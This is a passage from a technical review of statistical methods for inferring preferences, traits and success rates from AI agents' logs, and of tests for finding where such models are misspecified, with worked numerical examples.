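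An independence test can fail for more than one reason. If 60% of users want a central hotel and 40% want a quiet one, adding a second quiet hotel, C, shifts the pooled choices from 60–40 to 60–20–20, even though independence holds for each kind of user. The analyst then needs to separate the two kinds of user. Thurstonian models with independent noise can also mispredict choices between near-copies, and the usual remedy is to allow correlated noise between similar options.

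No such remedy helps if adding C makes the agent choose A more often. In any random-utility model with fixed values and a fixed noise distribution, adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

### Inferring rewards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. The analyst observes an agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and infers the reward function that the agent seems to pursue. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, and three are standard. Under optimality, the agent always takes an action with the highest long-run reward. Under Boltzmann rationality, it follows a logit model in which the values are long-run rewards. Under maximal causal entropy, it balances earning reward against keeping its actions random.

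Real behaviour rarely fits optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy exactly. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their analysis of when a wrong assumption still leads to the right reward, given unlimited data. They count an inferred reward as right if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They found that optimality was highly sensitive to misspecification, Boltzmann rationality was robust to at least a moderate amount, and maximal causal entropy was in between. None of the three was robust to a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, or to a wrong description of how actions change the situation.

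So whether a small error matters depends on where it is. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 95% of the time. A strictly optimal agent would take both only if they were equally good, so an analyst who assumes optimality infers indifference. The Boltzmann assumption gives the right ranking here, and would still do so if the noise had a different shape, as long as the agent took the better action more often. An order effect can break that condition. In a shop that always lists product A second, the agent in the earlier example buys B 55% of the time, so an analyst using the Boltzmann assumption would infer a higher reward for B, even though the agent values A more.

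A wrong discount factor can do as much damage even when the model fits well. For example, suppose an agent can make a quick fix with a reward of 1 now or a thorough repair with a reward of 1.5 after five steps. Its discount factor is 0.9, so the repair is worth 1.5 × 0.9^5, or 0.89, when the agent chooses. If the agent follows a logit model with differences in value multiplied by 10, it chooses the repair 24% of the time. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can reproduce the 24% exactly, but only by setting the repair's reward to 0.93, below that of the quick fix. If a faster tool then removes the delay, the agent chooses the repair 99% of the time, but the analyst's model predicts 33%. Skalse and Abate point out that analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

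One response is to model the imperfections in agents' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds lapses to the Boltzmann rule, so that with some probability the choice does not depend on the options' values. Like the 99.5% ceiling that METR tried on its success curve, a lapse rate keeps a few odd choices from distorting the other parameters. The paper also combines choices from many economic tests, because no single test identifies all the preferences in its utility function.

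### Ranges from weaker assumptions

The alternative is to assume less and accept a range of answers. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) do this for pricing algorithms in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*. Regret is the average payoff that the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight, minus the average payoff that the agent actually earned. Lomys and Magnolfi assume only that regret disappears in the long run, which is guaranteed for many learning algorithms. They make no assumptions about what the algorithm knows or how it chooses.

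Suppose a seller's algorithm settles on a price of $200 and makes a sale in 50% of periods. It would have sold in 60% of periods at $190 and in 30% at $220. If c is the seller's cost per item, having no regret requires

0.5(200 − c) ≥ 0.6(190 − c) and 0.5(200 − c) ≥ 0.3(220 − c).

The first condition implies that the cost is at least $140, and the second that it is at most $170, so the seller earns between $30 and $60 per sale. If the analyst allows a regret of $1 per period because the algorithm may still be learning, the range for the cost widens to between $130 and $175.

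The data can also rule out the assumption. If the seller would have made a sale in 40% of periods at $220, the second condition would put the cost at $120 or less. That contradicts the first condition, so no cost would be consistent with zero regret.

Lomys and Magnolfi applied their method to the largest sellers on Swappa, a marketplace for used phones, and estimated average markups of $21 to $51 per phone. This range is wide, but narrow enough to support their conclusion that these sellers earn less per phone than centralised resellers do.

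The method requires an estimate of what would have happened at other prices, and it suits markets with many sellers better than concentrated ones, where algorithms might learn to collude. Also, some learning algorithms are designed to have low regret, but language models are not guaranteed to have it. An agent that repeats its first choice regardless of the results can have high regret for as long as it runs.

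### Users whose agents make the same choices

Analysts may also have to infer a person's preferences from the choices of the agent that serves them. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, gives the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. At current prices the same hotel is best for both, so the logs look identical. The hotel's owner therefore can't tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or in transport links.

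Suppose soundproofing is worth 0.5 more than transport links to the first kind of customer and 0.3 less to the second. If both kinds of agent produce the same pattern of bookings, the average advantage of soundproofing could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, depending on the unknown mix of customers.

Let A be a matrix in which each column gives the probability of each logged action for one kind of customer. Let p list each kind's share of all customers, and let d list the benefit to each kind. The log gives the overall action frequencies, A·p. Gupta applies the standard result that these frequencies identify the average benefit, d·p, for every possible mix of customers only if d is a weighted sum of the rows of A. An analyst may therefore be able to answer one product question without being able to work out the full mix.

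Gupta tried this on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, with 4,800 requests to choose among four options for users with invented preferences. Mini found the best option in 73% of test tasks and Nano in 56%. The range of possible benefits included zero for all 36 comparisons, so Gupta could not tell from the logs which investment was better. The results were no better with a simulated agent that always chose the best option, so the agents' mistakes were not the main obstacle.

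The experiment doesn't prove that the choices lacked the information. The logs recorded only the type of product chosen, sometimes with the context, and the ranges were wide partly because the data was limited. In a separate simulation, Gupta made different users' actions almost identical. Unlimited data would have identified the answer, but 5,120 observations never did.

Recording different information helped more. In a follow-up with nine comparisons per model, none could be settled from the action logs. Three could be settled when the AI model also reported the user's most important stated preference, and seven when a simple program copied the stated preferences from the input. The study is a preprint by a single author and involved no real customers, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The simulation was also built so that the stated preferences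 determined the benefits, which would not be true of real customers' statements.

When nobody has stated a preference, an experimenter can vary the menu of options. Gupta cites work showing that choices across different menus can identify some preferences that choices from a fixed menu cannot. In the hotel example, the experimenter could offer a quiet room far from the meeting and a noisy one next to it at the same price, and record which one each agent books.

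## Behavioural traits estimated from many trajectories

A utility model predicts choices between options the analyst has listed. Trait models aim more broadly to describe an agent by a few scores, such as how much it plans, that should hold across tasks. If they do, a developer can measure a new AI model on some tasks and know roughly how it will behave on others. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates six such traits from public records of agents' runs.

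### From runs to features

Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and kept 27,803, which cover 80 AI models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task. Of the steps that reduced the dataset, a cap of 30 runs for each combination of AI model, task type and harness removed the most runs.

This selection limits what the traits can describe. The researchers excluded runs with fewer than five steps, so the scores may not apply to very short tasks. Where outcomes were known, they balanced successes and failures, which gives failed runs more weight than they would have in ordinary use. Just over half the sample comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

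For each run they calculated 318 features. 107 are linguistic, mostly the percentage of words in a given category of LIWC-22, a dictionary that psychologists use to study writing style. The other 211 are functional, and record how common each of ten kinds of behaviour is, such as planning, reasoning or executing, which kinds follow each other and when in the run they occur. To identify these behaviours, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight AI model from OpenAI, labelled short quotes from every step as one of the ten kinds.

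The labels are a weak point. A human annotator labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and the researchers measured agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and slightly below zero for evaluation and reflection. GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 of the steps, while the human marked it in 11. Errors like these can still produce a stable feature. If GPT-OSS-120B mislabels a phrase that one AI model uses often as planning, that AI model will appear to plan a lot on every task.

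### Adjusting for task and harness

An agent that writes many plans may do so because its harness asks for them. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted each feature y with

y = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + e,

where μ is a baseline, e is what remains unexplained, and the other terms are the effects of the task type, the harness and the AI model. They then subtracted α and β from every run. The γ term matters even though they didn't subtract it. Without it, if one AI model supplied most of a harness's runs, the regression would attribute that AI model's habits to the harness. They also dropped harnesses that had run only one AI model.

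The formula assumes that a harness shifts every AI model by the same amount. But a harness that requires a plan before each action might raise planning by 50 percentage points in an AI model that seldom plans and by 5 in one that nearly always does. If the fitted shift is 27.5 points for both, data from that harness will make the first model look 22.5 points more inclined to plan than it is, and the second 22.5 points less. Their scores then depend partly on which harnesses they were run in.

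### What the filters remove

Zhao and colleagues kept only the features that passed three filters. First, a feature had to be reproducible, meaning that averages from half of an AI model's runs on a type of task matched those from the other half with a reliability of at least 0.7. This left 179 features. Second, differences between AI models had to carry over from one type of task to another, with an average correlation of at least 0.3, which left 118. Third, at least 10% of a feature's variance had to come from differences between AI models rather than between runs of the same model. This left 79 features, of which 31 are functional and 48 are linguistic.

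The second filter removed 61 features that AI models reproduced reliably within a type of task. Suppose one AI model states a plan in 60% of its steps when coding and 20% in conversation, while another does so in 30% when coding and 50% in conversation. Both average 40%. If the differences between other AI models are also inconsistent across task types, the feature fails the filter, although an operator choosing an agent for coding would want to know about the 30-point difference in coding.

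The third filter removed another 39 features because AI models barely differed on them. If every agent failed to check its work after an error, the filter would also remove a feature that records this, so the traits can't be used to detect faults that all agents share.

Because of these filters, the stability of the surviving features is weak evidence that agents' behaviour is stable in general. The threshold for carrying over between tasks, a correlation of 0.3, is also low. If values are normally distributed and two AI models are compared at this correlation, the one with the higher value on one type of task also has the higher value on another 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The share of behaviour labelled as planning has a correlation of 0.52, which raises the figure to 67%.

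Individual runs are even harder to predict. For the same planning feature, 76% of the variance after adjustment is between runs of the same AI model. Averages over many runs can therefore distinguish AI models well even when the score predicts the next run poorly.

An analyst can also report how much behaviour depends on the task instead of filtering out the task's effect. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes runs by 12 structural features, such as the average length of actions, and calculates how similar an agent's runs are across all tasks and within single tasks. If runs are much more alike within tasks than across them, the behaviour depends on the task.

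### Six factors and how stable they are

Factor analysis is a method for explaining the correlations between features with a few hidden scores, called factors. Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature over all of an AI model's runs and calculated the matrix R of correlations between the averaged features. The method approximates R by ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Λ contains the loadings (how strongly each feature depends on each factor) and Ψ contains the variance specific to single features. The researchers kept a factor only if it accounted for more variance than 95% of the corresponding factors in random data.

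They found two functional factors, which they called planful and deliberate, and four linguistic ones: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful and GPT-5.1 the least. The functional factors explain 78% of the variance between AI models' averages and the linguistic ones 71%, but only for features that had already passed the filters.

Some of the structure also follows from how the features are defined. Zhao and colleagues describe a planful AI model as one that returns to planning after it evaluates or reflects. If a model states a plan in 70% of its steps at random, planning will follow evaluation, reflection and execution 70% of the time each, so differences in the overall amount of planning are enough to make these features rise and fall together. One could test for a real tendency to return to planning by shuffling the steps within each run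 and recalculating the features.

The main robustness test repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. Both functional factors reappeared every time with nearly the same loadings. The linguistic analysis gave between three and six factors. The absolutist factor was the least stable, and its loadings changed considerably without the software engineering tasks.

This test shows that no single type of task creates the functional factors. It doesn't use an AI model's scores to predict its behaviour on the omitted tasks, and it doesn't omit any harnesses. We can roughly estimate how accurate such predictions would be from the correlations between tasks. If every pair of task types had a correlation of 0.52 for planning, even an average over an unlimited number of task types would explain only 52% of the variance between AI models on a new task type.

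The published scores also list Claude Opus 4.5 under two identifiers, one with a date and one without. On the absolutist factor, one entry is 2.4 standard deviations above average and the other is 0.7 below. If both identifiers refer to the same AI model, its score on this factor depends heavily on which runs it was estimated from.

Planfulness and success had a correlation of 0.38 across AI models, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that planfulness directly aids success. The correlation doesn't establish that planning is the cause, because newer models are more planful and probably also better in other ways.

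### Placing agents by the probabilities they give to actions

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare agents using a fixed set of recorded runs as a reference, without running the agents or selecting features. At each step, an agent's harness builds a prompt from the recorded history, and the researchers measure the probability that the AI model gives to the next recorded action.

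Let ℓ_i be the logarithm of this probability for agent i at a given step. Each agent has one coordinate per step, which is ℓ_i minus the agent's average over all reference steps, divided by the square root of the number of steps. The squared distance D² between two agents is the variance, over all reference steps, of the difference d between their log-probabilities. Two agents are close if they assign relatively high probability to the same actions in the same situations, even if one assigns higher probabilities overall.

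These distances approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between the runs that the two agents would produce on their own:

K ≈ (T/2)·D²,

where T is the average length of a reference run. The approximation rests on the fact that, for similar distributions, the divergence is about half the average squared log-ratio. For a choice between two actions, with probabilities of 60% and 40% for one agent and 50% each for the other, the divergence is 0.0201 nats and the approximation gives 0.0199. If one agent has 90% and 10% and the other the reverse, the figures are 1.76 and 2.41.

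Fujikawa and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

L·ε²·(ε/4 + λ/2 + 3u) + μ²/(2T), with u = √(log(8/δ)/(2N)).

Here L is the maximum length of a run, N is the number of reference runs, and ε is the largest difference between the agents' log-probabilities for any action. The distribution of the agents' own runs differs from that of the reference runs by at most λ, and μ is the average over reference runs of the summed log-ratio. Adding reference runs reduces only u.

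The bound is loose even for similar agents. If their probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 1.65 (ε = 0.5), λ is 0.2, μ is zero and there are 500 reference runs, then at δ = 0.05 the error could reach 0.44·L·ε². The divergence can't exceed 0.5·L·ε², so the bound rules out very little. It also doesn't cover most pairs of different AI models, whose probabilities can differ by far more than this.

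The researchers therefore measured the divergence directly for eight AI models in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The map's estimates put the 28 pairs of models in almost the correct order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but overstated the divergences by a median factor of 7.5. Increasing the number of reference runs from 100 to 3,200 made the estimates much less variable but did not change that factor.

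Actions that neither agent would take may explain part of the overstatement. If one agent gives an action a probability of 0.1% and another 0.001%, the difference hardly affects what either does, but it counts heavily if the action appears in a third agent's reference run.

### One map, four environments

In a larger test, Fujikawa and colleagues used 500 reference runs, generated by two AI models in ALFWorld, to place 100 open-weight AI models on a map. They then predicted each AI model's success rate from its coordinates and the results of the other 99. The predictions covered 50 tasks each from ALFWorld (new tasks), TextWorld (text adventures), BFCL (function calling) and MiniWoB++ (small web tasks). The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

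| Environment | Predicting the average | Number of parameters | Nearest neighbours on the map | Regression on coordinates | Coordinates and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16.4 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| TextWorld | 29.0 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| BFCL | 16.1 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| MiniWoB++ | 27.5 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 22.9 | 21.1 |

In ALFWorld, the map predicts success very well, given that a success rate measured from 50 single attempts can itself have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. In MiniWoB++, an AI model's neighbours on the map predict its success slightly worse than the overall average does, and the number of parameters predicts it better than the map coordinates do.

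In ALFWorld, an AI model's action sequences were closer to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of other AI models, by 0.88 standard deviations. For five neighbours chosen for their similar success rates, the difference was only 0.65. So in ALFWorld the map reflects how agents work as well as how often they succeed. In BFCL, the difference was 0.26 for the nearest neighbours on the map and 0.30 for those chosen by success rate. The researchers ran each task only once per AI model, so they can't compare these differences with the variation between runs of the same AI model.

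They also used maps to study harnesses. Starting from a simple harness, they added retrieval of earlier steps, summaries of the history, repeated planning or written reasoning. Each addition moves an AI model to a new position, and they tested whether the sum of two moves predicts the position with both additions. For 12 AI models on τ-bench, the median cosine between predicted and actual moves was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine was highest for retrieval with planning, at 0.97, and lowest for planning with written reasoning, at 0.81. For planning with written reasoning, the actual move was also about a quarter shorter than predicted, perhaps because the two additions have some of the same effects.

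With six AI models, the median cosine between the predicted and actual moves was 0.81 on SWE-bench and 0.63 in ALFWorld. Even with the best rescaling, a prediction with a cosine of 0.63 misses by 78% of the length of the actual move. These tests compare positions on the map and don't show how the agents would behave when run.

The trait model's adjustment requires that a harness shifts the behaviour of different AI models in the same way. Fujikawa and colleagues plot shifts for τ-bench that look parallel across AI models, but they did not analyse this pattern.

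A map keeps task-specific behaviour that the trait filters discard, but only for situations that occur in the reference runs. If two agents differ only in what they do after a server refuses access, and no reference run includes a refusal, their coordinates will be identical. A developer can reduce this problem by adding recorded histories of the situations that matter, rather than waiting for each new agent to reach them. The method needs the probability that an agent's model assigns to a given text, which many commercial providers don't supply.

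### A good R-squared with a high Pearson ratio

In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive categories of behaviour separately for each set of runs, so a category doesn't have to apply across tasks. Language models label incidents in the runs, group them into categories and stop when further runs add few new categories. The researchers then regress failure on which categories occur in a run and which related categories occur together.

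In the web-browsing runs of Go-Browse, clicking a visible button has a coefficient of −2.59, so it is associated with success. Clicking and then finishing without checking the result has a coefficient of +3.28. When both features are present, the coefficients sum to +0.69, which doubles the odds of failure. A trait score for clicking alone would not capture this reversal.

The table shows how well the regressions fit. Nagelkerke's R-squared measures how much the features raise the likelihood, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates the R-squared that the same number of irrelevant features would reach by fitting noise, assuming successes and failures are equally common.

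| Runs | Number | Coefficients | R-squared | Pearson ratio | R-squared from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, smaller set | 170 | 36 | 0.618 | 1.809 | 0.25 |
| τ-bench, larger set | 792 | 30 | 0.106 | 1.035 | 0.05 |
| Go-Browse | 734 | 49 | 0.431 | 0.992 | 0.09 |
| SWE-agent | 396 | 68 | 0.483 | 1.037 | 0.21 |

The smaller τ-bench set has the best R-squared and the worst Pearson ratio. To calculate the ratio, the analyst takes each run's outcome y (1 for failure, 0 for success) and predicted probability p, adds up

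(y − p)² / (p(1 − p)),

and divides by the number of runs minus the number of fitted parameters. If the probabilities are right, each term averages 1, so the ratio should be about 1.

A ratio well above 1 usually indicates overdispersion, meaning that outcomes vary more than the model allows. This happens with grouped data, such as the number of failures in five runs of the same task. If those runs have a correlation of 0.2, because tasks differ in difficulty or runs share a fault, the variance of the number of failures is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if the runs were independent. The usual remedy is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of the ratio, here 1.34. A coefficient that was 2.5 standard errors from zero would then be 1.9 standard errors from zero, and no longer significant at the 5% level.

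Lu and colleagues, however, predict single outcomes. The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is always p(1 − p), so hidden differences between tasks can't raise it if p is right on average for runs with the same features. Their excess therefore suggests that some probabilities are wrong, perhaps because the regression lacks a relevant feature or because a language model mislabelled some runs. The excess could also be due to chance, since a few surprising runs can dominate the sum. A ratio of 1.809 implies a sum of about 241 instead of the expected 133, so a single failure with a predicted probability of 1%, which adds 99, could account for nearly all of the excess.

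Such a run has little effect on R-squared because R-squared depends on the logarithm of the probability. If the model had given the surprising outcome a probability of 68%, which is about typical for this regression, instead of 1%, R-squared would rise only from 0.62 to 0.65, while the Pearson ratio would fall from 1.81 to 1.07. A good R-squared therefore doesn't rule out large errors on a few runs.

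A ratio near 1 is not much reassurance either. If a model predicts 50% for every run, every term is exactly 1 whatever the outcomes are. The larger τ-bench set is close to this case because its features barely move the predictions away from 50%.

The thousand runs with a 90% success rate show the same weakness. A model with a single success rate has a Pearson ratio of 1.00, even though its predicted rate is 38 points too high in the rare regime. If the analyst groups the runs by regime and compares the number of successes in each group with the prediction, the ratio is 84.

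## How hidden errors are found

Each of the seven models did well on some overall measure, yet each is wrong or untested on a narrower question.

| Model | Overall test it passed | Where it is wrong or untested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's success curve | Error on held-out task families close to that of rival curves | Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes | A spline shared by all agents predicts held-out families better |
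| Constant or falling hazard | Fits success rates about as well as METR's curve | Whether the hazard rises or falls within a task | All three patterns can produce the same curve, and no interval from repeated runs indicated a falling hazard |
| TraceToChain's Markov chain | Kolmogorov–Smirnov and AIC checks on simulated runs | Real traces, and several runs of one task | In SWE-agent traces, the step before last also helps to predict the next one |
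| ProbGuard's Markov chain | 65% fewer unsafe runs with re-prompting | States that merge different histories, and high predicted risks | Roughly 52% of halted runs were heading for a violation, where the chain predicted over 70% |
| Reinforcement learning fitted to DeepSeek | Best predictive score of four candidates | Behaviour over a whole game | Simulated players work in 66% of rounds, DeepSeek in 1% |
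| Utilities fitted to language models | About 94% accuracy on held-out pairs | The order of the options, and larger menus | GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" in both orders |
| Behavioural traits | The planful and deliberate factors recur whichever task type is left out | Single runs and new harnesses | 76% of the variance in one planning feature is between runs of the same AI model |

Analysts found some of these errors without collecting new data. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's published results, Cho and colleagues counted steps in existing traces, and a posterior predictive check exposed the failure for DeepSeek.

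Other questions need repeated runs of the same task, such as whether an agent's hazard rises or how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Some questions need a new experiment because the relevant factor never varies in the log. For example, an analyst can't use the log to estimate the effect of position in a shop that always lists the same product first, or the risk without an alert in a state where the monitor always issues one. An analyst who finds nothing wrong in a log has ruled out only the errors that the recorded situations and variables could reveal.

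### Residuals by regime

The simplest method compares outcomes with predictions one regime at a time. A residual is the outcome of a run (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the predicted probability. For run r of task i, the total residual in a regime is

D = Σ_i Σ_r (y_ir − p_i).

If the model is right and all runs are independent, D has a variance of Σ_i Σ_r p_i(1 − p_i). But runs of the same task tend to agree, so the analyst should treat the task as the unit and estimate the variance by

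V = Σ_i (Σ_r (y_ir − p_i))².

This formula adds up the residuals of each task before squaring, so it allows for that agreement.

Suppose a regime has 10 tasks with 8 runs each. The model predicts a 60% success rate, or 48 successes, but the agent succeeds only 36 times. If the runs were independent, the shortfall would be 2.7 standard deviations. If two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2 times as large, and the shortfall is only 1.2 standard deviations. When tasks come in families, it is safer to treat each family as one unit. Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's 228 tasks as 79 units when calculating their intervals.

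Regimes can be ranges of task length, versions of a harness or runs in which a tool failed. For a Markov chain, the analyst can also compare transition frequencies early and late in a run, because the chain uses the same probabilities at every step.

Counting tasks instead of runs shows how little data some regimes have. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. Suppose the curve predicts 50% success on those five, and the agent either always or never completes each one. If the curve is correct, the agent would still complete all five or none of them 6% of the time, so even those results could not reject the curve at the 5% level.

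### A flexible model as a benchmark

An analyst who doesn't know which regimes to check might start with the largest residuals. In the example of a thousand runs with a 90% success rate, these belong to the 100 failures, each with a residual of −0.9. But 76 of those failures are noise, because they come from ordinary runs, where the prediction is only 2 points off.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the small model with a flexible one, such as a neural network, fitted to the same data. Write f for the true probability, g for the small model's prediction, f̂ for the flexible model's prediction and σ² for the average noise variance. Then

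E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²,

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

The comparison with f̂ is the better guide to the small model's errors if the last two terms of the second line add up to less than σ². In the thousand runs, the mean squared residual is 0.09, of which noise accounts for 0.082 and the model's error for less than 0.008. A flexible model that had learned the correct rates would differ from the small one by 2 points on ordinary runs and 38 on rare ones, so the rare regime would be first on the list.

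Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 15 million answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Their small model, with 22 parameters, added up a value for each person or animal and subtracted penalties for the car swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally.

Its largest residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car hit the people. The small model predicted 11.5% and the neural network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of participants made that choice, so the 99.4% figure was probably an error in the data.

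The largest disagreements between the two models were more useful. They occurred when a person was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the small model predicted that 70% of participants would sacrifice the person, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals and repeated the procedure. After four rounds, the small model's accuracy on held-out answers had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

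A search like this can pick up chance patterns in one dataset, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new, preregistered experiments. One was that people protect criminals less than other humans when the alternative is to hit a dog. All 18 comparisons confirmed it. In the experiment on children who cross illegally, three of the four predicted effects were significant.

The method needs a lot of data. On small samples, the network predicted worse than the simple models, and even a large log contains few examples of a rare regime. Agrawal and colleagues began to trust the network once it outperformed the small model overall, but it could do that and still predict poorly in a rare regime. A flexible model also can't find the effect of a variable that the log omits.

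Moderate flexibility can be enough, as with Nguyen and Fithian's shared spline. They used a Murphy diagram to see where the spline helped. The diagram plots a model's error in deciding whether the success probability is above or below q, for every q between 0 and 1. METR's common-slope curve did worse than the spline at almost every q above 0.4. A model that does better at every q also does better on log loss, squared error and every other proper scoring rule.

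### Completeness

A benchmark also helps to interpret a single error figure. A log loss of 0.40 may be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the agent is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore define completeness as the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (naive loss − model's loss) / (naive loss − lowest achievable loss).

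If a naive rule has a loss of 0.69 nats per run, the model 0.40 and the best possible predictor 0.35, completeness is 0.29/0.34, or 85%. Because this is an average, the remaining gap of 0.05 nats per run could be spread evenly or come entirely from 5% of the runs, where the model's loss would average 1 nat more than the best predictor's.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, a 2019 working paper, estimates the lowest achievable loss with a lookup table that predicts the average outcome for each combination of recorded features. A model's completeness is its improvement over a naive rule, as a percentage of the lookup table's improvement. In one application, 179 students put a value on 50 lotteries. The mean squared error was 104 for the naive rule, 67 for prospect theory (a standard model of choice under risk) and 66 for the lookup table. Prospect theory was 95% complete, and expected-utility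 theory was 11% complete. Researchers could improve substantially on prospect theory here only by recording more information, such as differences between the students.

A model's completeness can vary by regime. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete for one set of games and 97% complete for another set, in which one simple strategy was clearly best.

The one-rate model of the thousand runs is 93% complete if the naive rule is a coin flip. It is 99% complete on the ordinary runs, but on the rare ones its loss is 1.160, much worse than the coin flip's 0.693. If the naive rule instead predicts the overall success rate, the same model is 0% complete.

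The best possible predictive accuracy depends on the features in the table. For tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, a curve that predicts a 50% chance of success may be as good as any rule based on task length alone. A table with a row for each task would predict far better, because GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of those tasks.

A high completeness score can also mean that a model is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which is high when a model rules out many conceivable patterns. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that counts a theory's poorly fitting parameter values as well as its best-fitting one.

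### Tests that need no rival model

Halbert White's 1982 paper on misspecified models also introduced a test that requires neither a list of regimes nor a flexible benchmark. Let s be the slope of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the model is correct, then at the true parameters

E[s·sᵀ] = −E[H].

The information matrix can be calculated in two ways, each of which gives an estimate of how uncertain the fitted parameters are. White's test compares the two matrices, and a large discrepancy is evidence that the model is misspecified (Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026, *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*).

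In a model with one success rate p, each task is one observation, with S successes in n runs. The log-likelihood's first derivative with respect to the log-odds of p is S − np, and its second derivative is −np(1 − p). The test therefore checks whether (S − np)² averages np(1 − p), which means checking whether results differ between tasks only as much as expected by chance.

Both checks in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* could miss that an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 30% on the other half. White's test detects this easily. With five runs per task, a constant 60% success rate would give a variance of 1.2 in the number of successes per task, but the true variance is 3.0. Over 100 tasks, the difference is about 12 standard errors.

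However, the test cannot detect errors in the one-rate model of the thousand runs when each task has only one run. The average of (y − p)² always equals p(1 − p) at the fitted rate, so the model would pass with any amount of data.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) lists omitted variables, nonlinearity, a wrong curve and heterogeneity among the faults that the test can detect. But its sensitivity is uneven. For single successes and failures,

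(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p),

so the test amounts to a check on residuals with weights proportional to 1 − 2p. These weights are zero at p = 0.5. On METR's curve, the test would be almost blind to errors close to an agent's 50% horizon.

Conditional moment tests let the analyst choose the weights. If a model's probabilities are right, then

E[h(x)·(y − p(x))] = 0

for any function h of the situation x. Setting h to 1 inside a regime and 0 outside gives the regime's total residual. Setting it to the square of log task length checks for a bend that a logistic curve can't reproduce.

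Fitting an unweighted logistic curve by maximum likelihood forces the average to be zero for h = 1 and h = log t, whether or not the curve is right, so these choices test nothing. For other choices of h, the standard error must account for the parameters having been estimated from the same data. The test can find only errors that vary with the chosen h.

White's original test compares many numbers when the model is large. For example, a Markov chain with 30 free probabilities has an information matrix with 465 distinct entries. *Assessment of Misspecification in CDMs Using a Generalized Information Matrix Test* (2024) reduces the comparison to a single number based on determinants, and Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari's tests use one or two numbers regardless of model size. Differences can cancel out in such a summary, and a rejection doesn't show which part of the model is wrong.

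*The Panel Information Matrix Test* (2026) distinguishes a wrong formula from stable differences between individuals by giving each individual its own parameter. In an agent log, tasks could take the place of individuals, but the theory requires many runs of each task, and the variable under test would have to change between those runs. The time a human needs for a task stays the same in every run, so the method could not check the shape of METR's curve.

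### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced to protect groups of people from biased risk scores, requires a model to be calibrated within every subset in a chosen collection. For each subset S and each predicted value v,

|E[y − p(x) | x in S, p(x) = v]| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. The one-rate model is calibrated overall, but it fails this test if the collection includes the rare regime.

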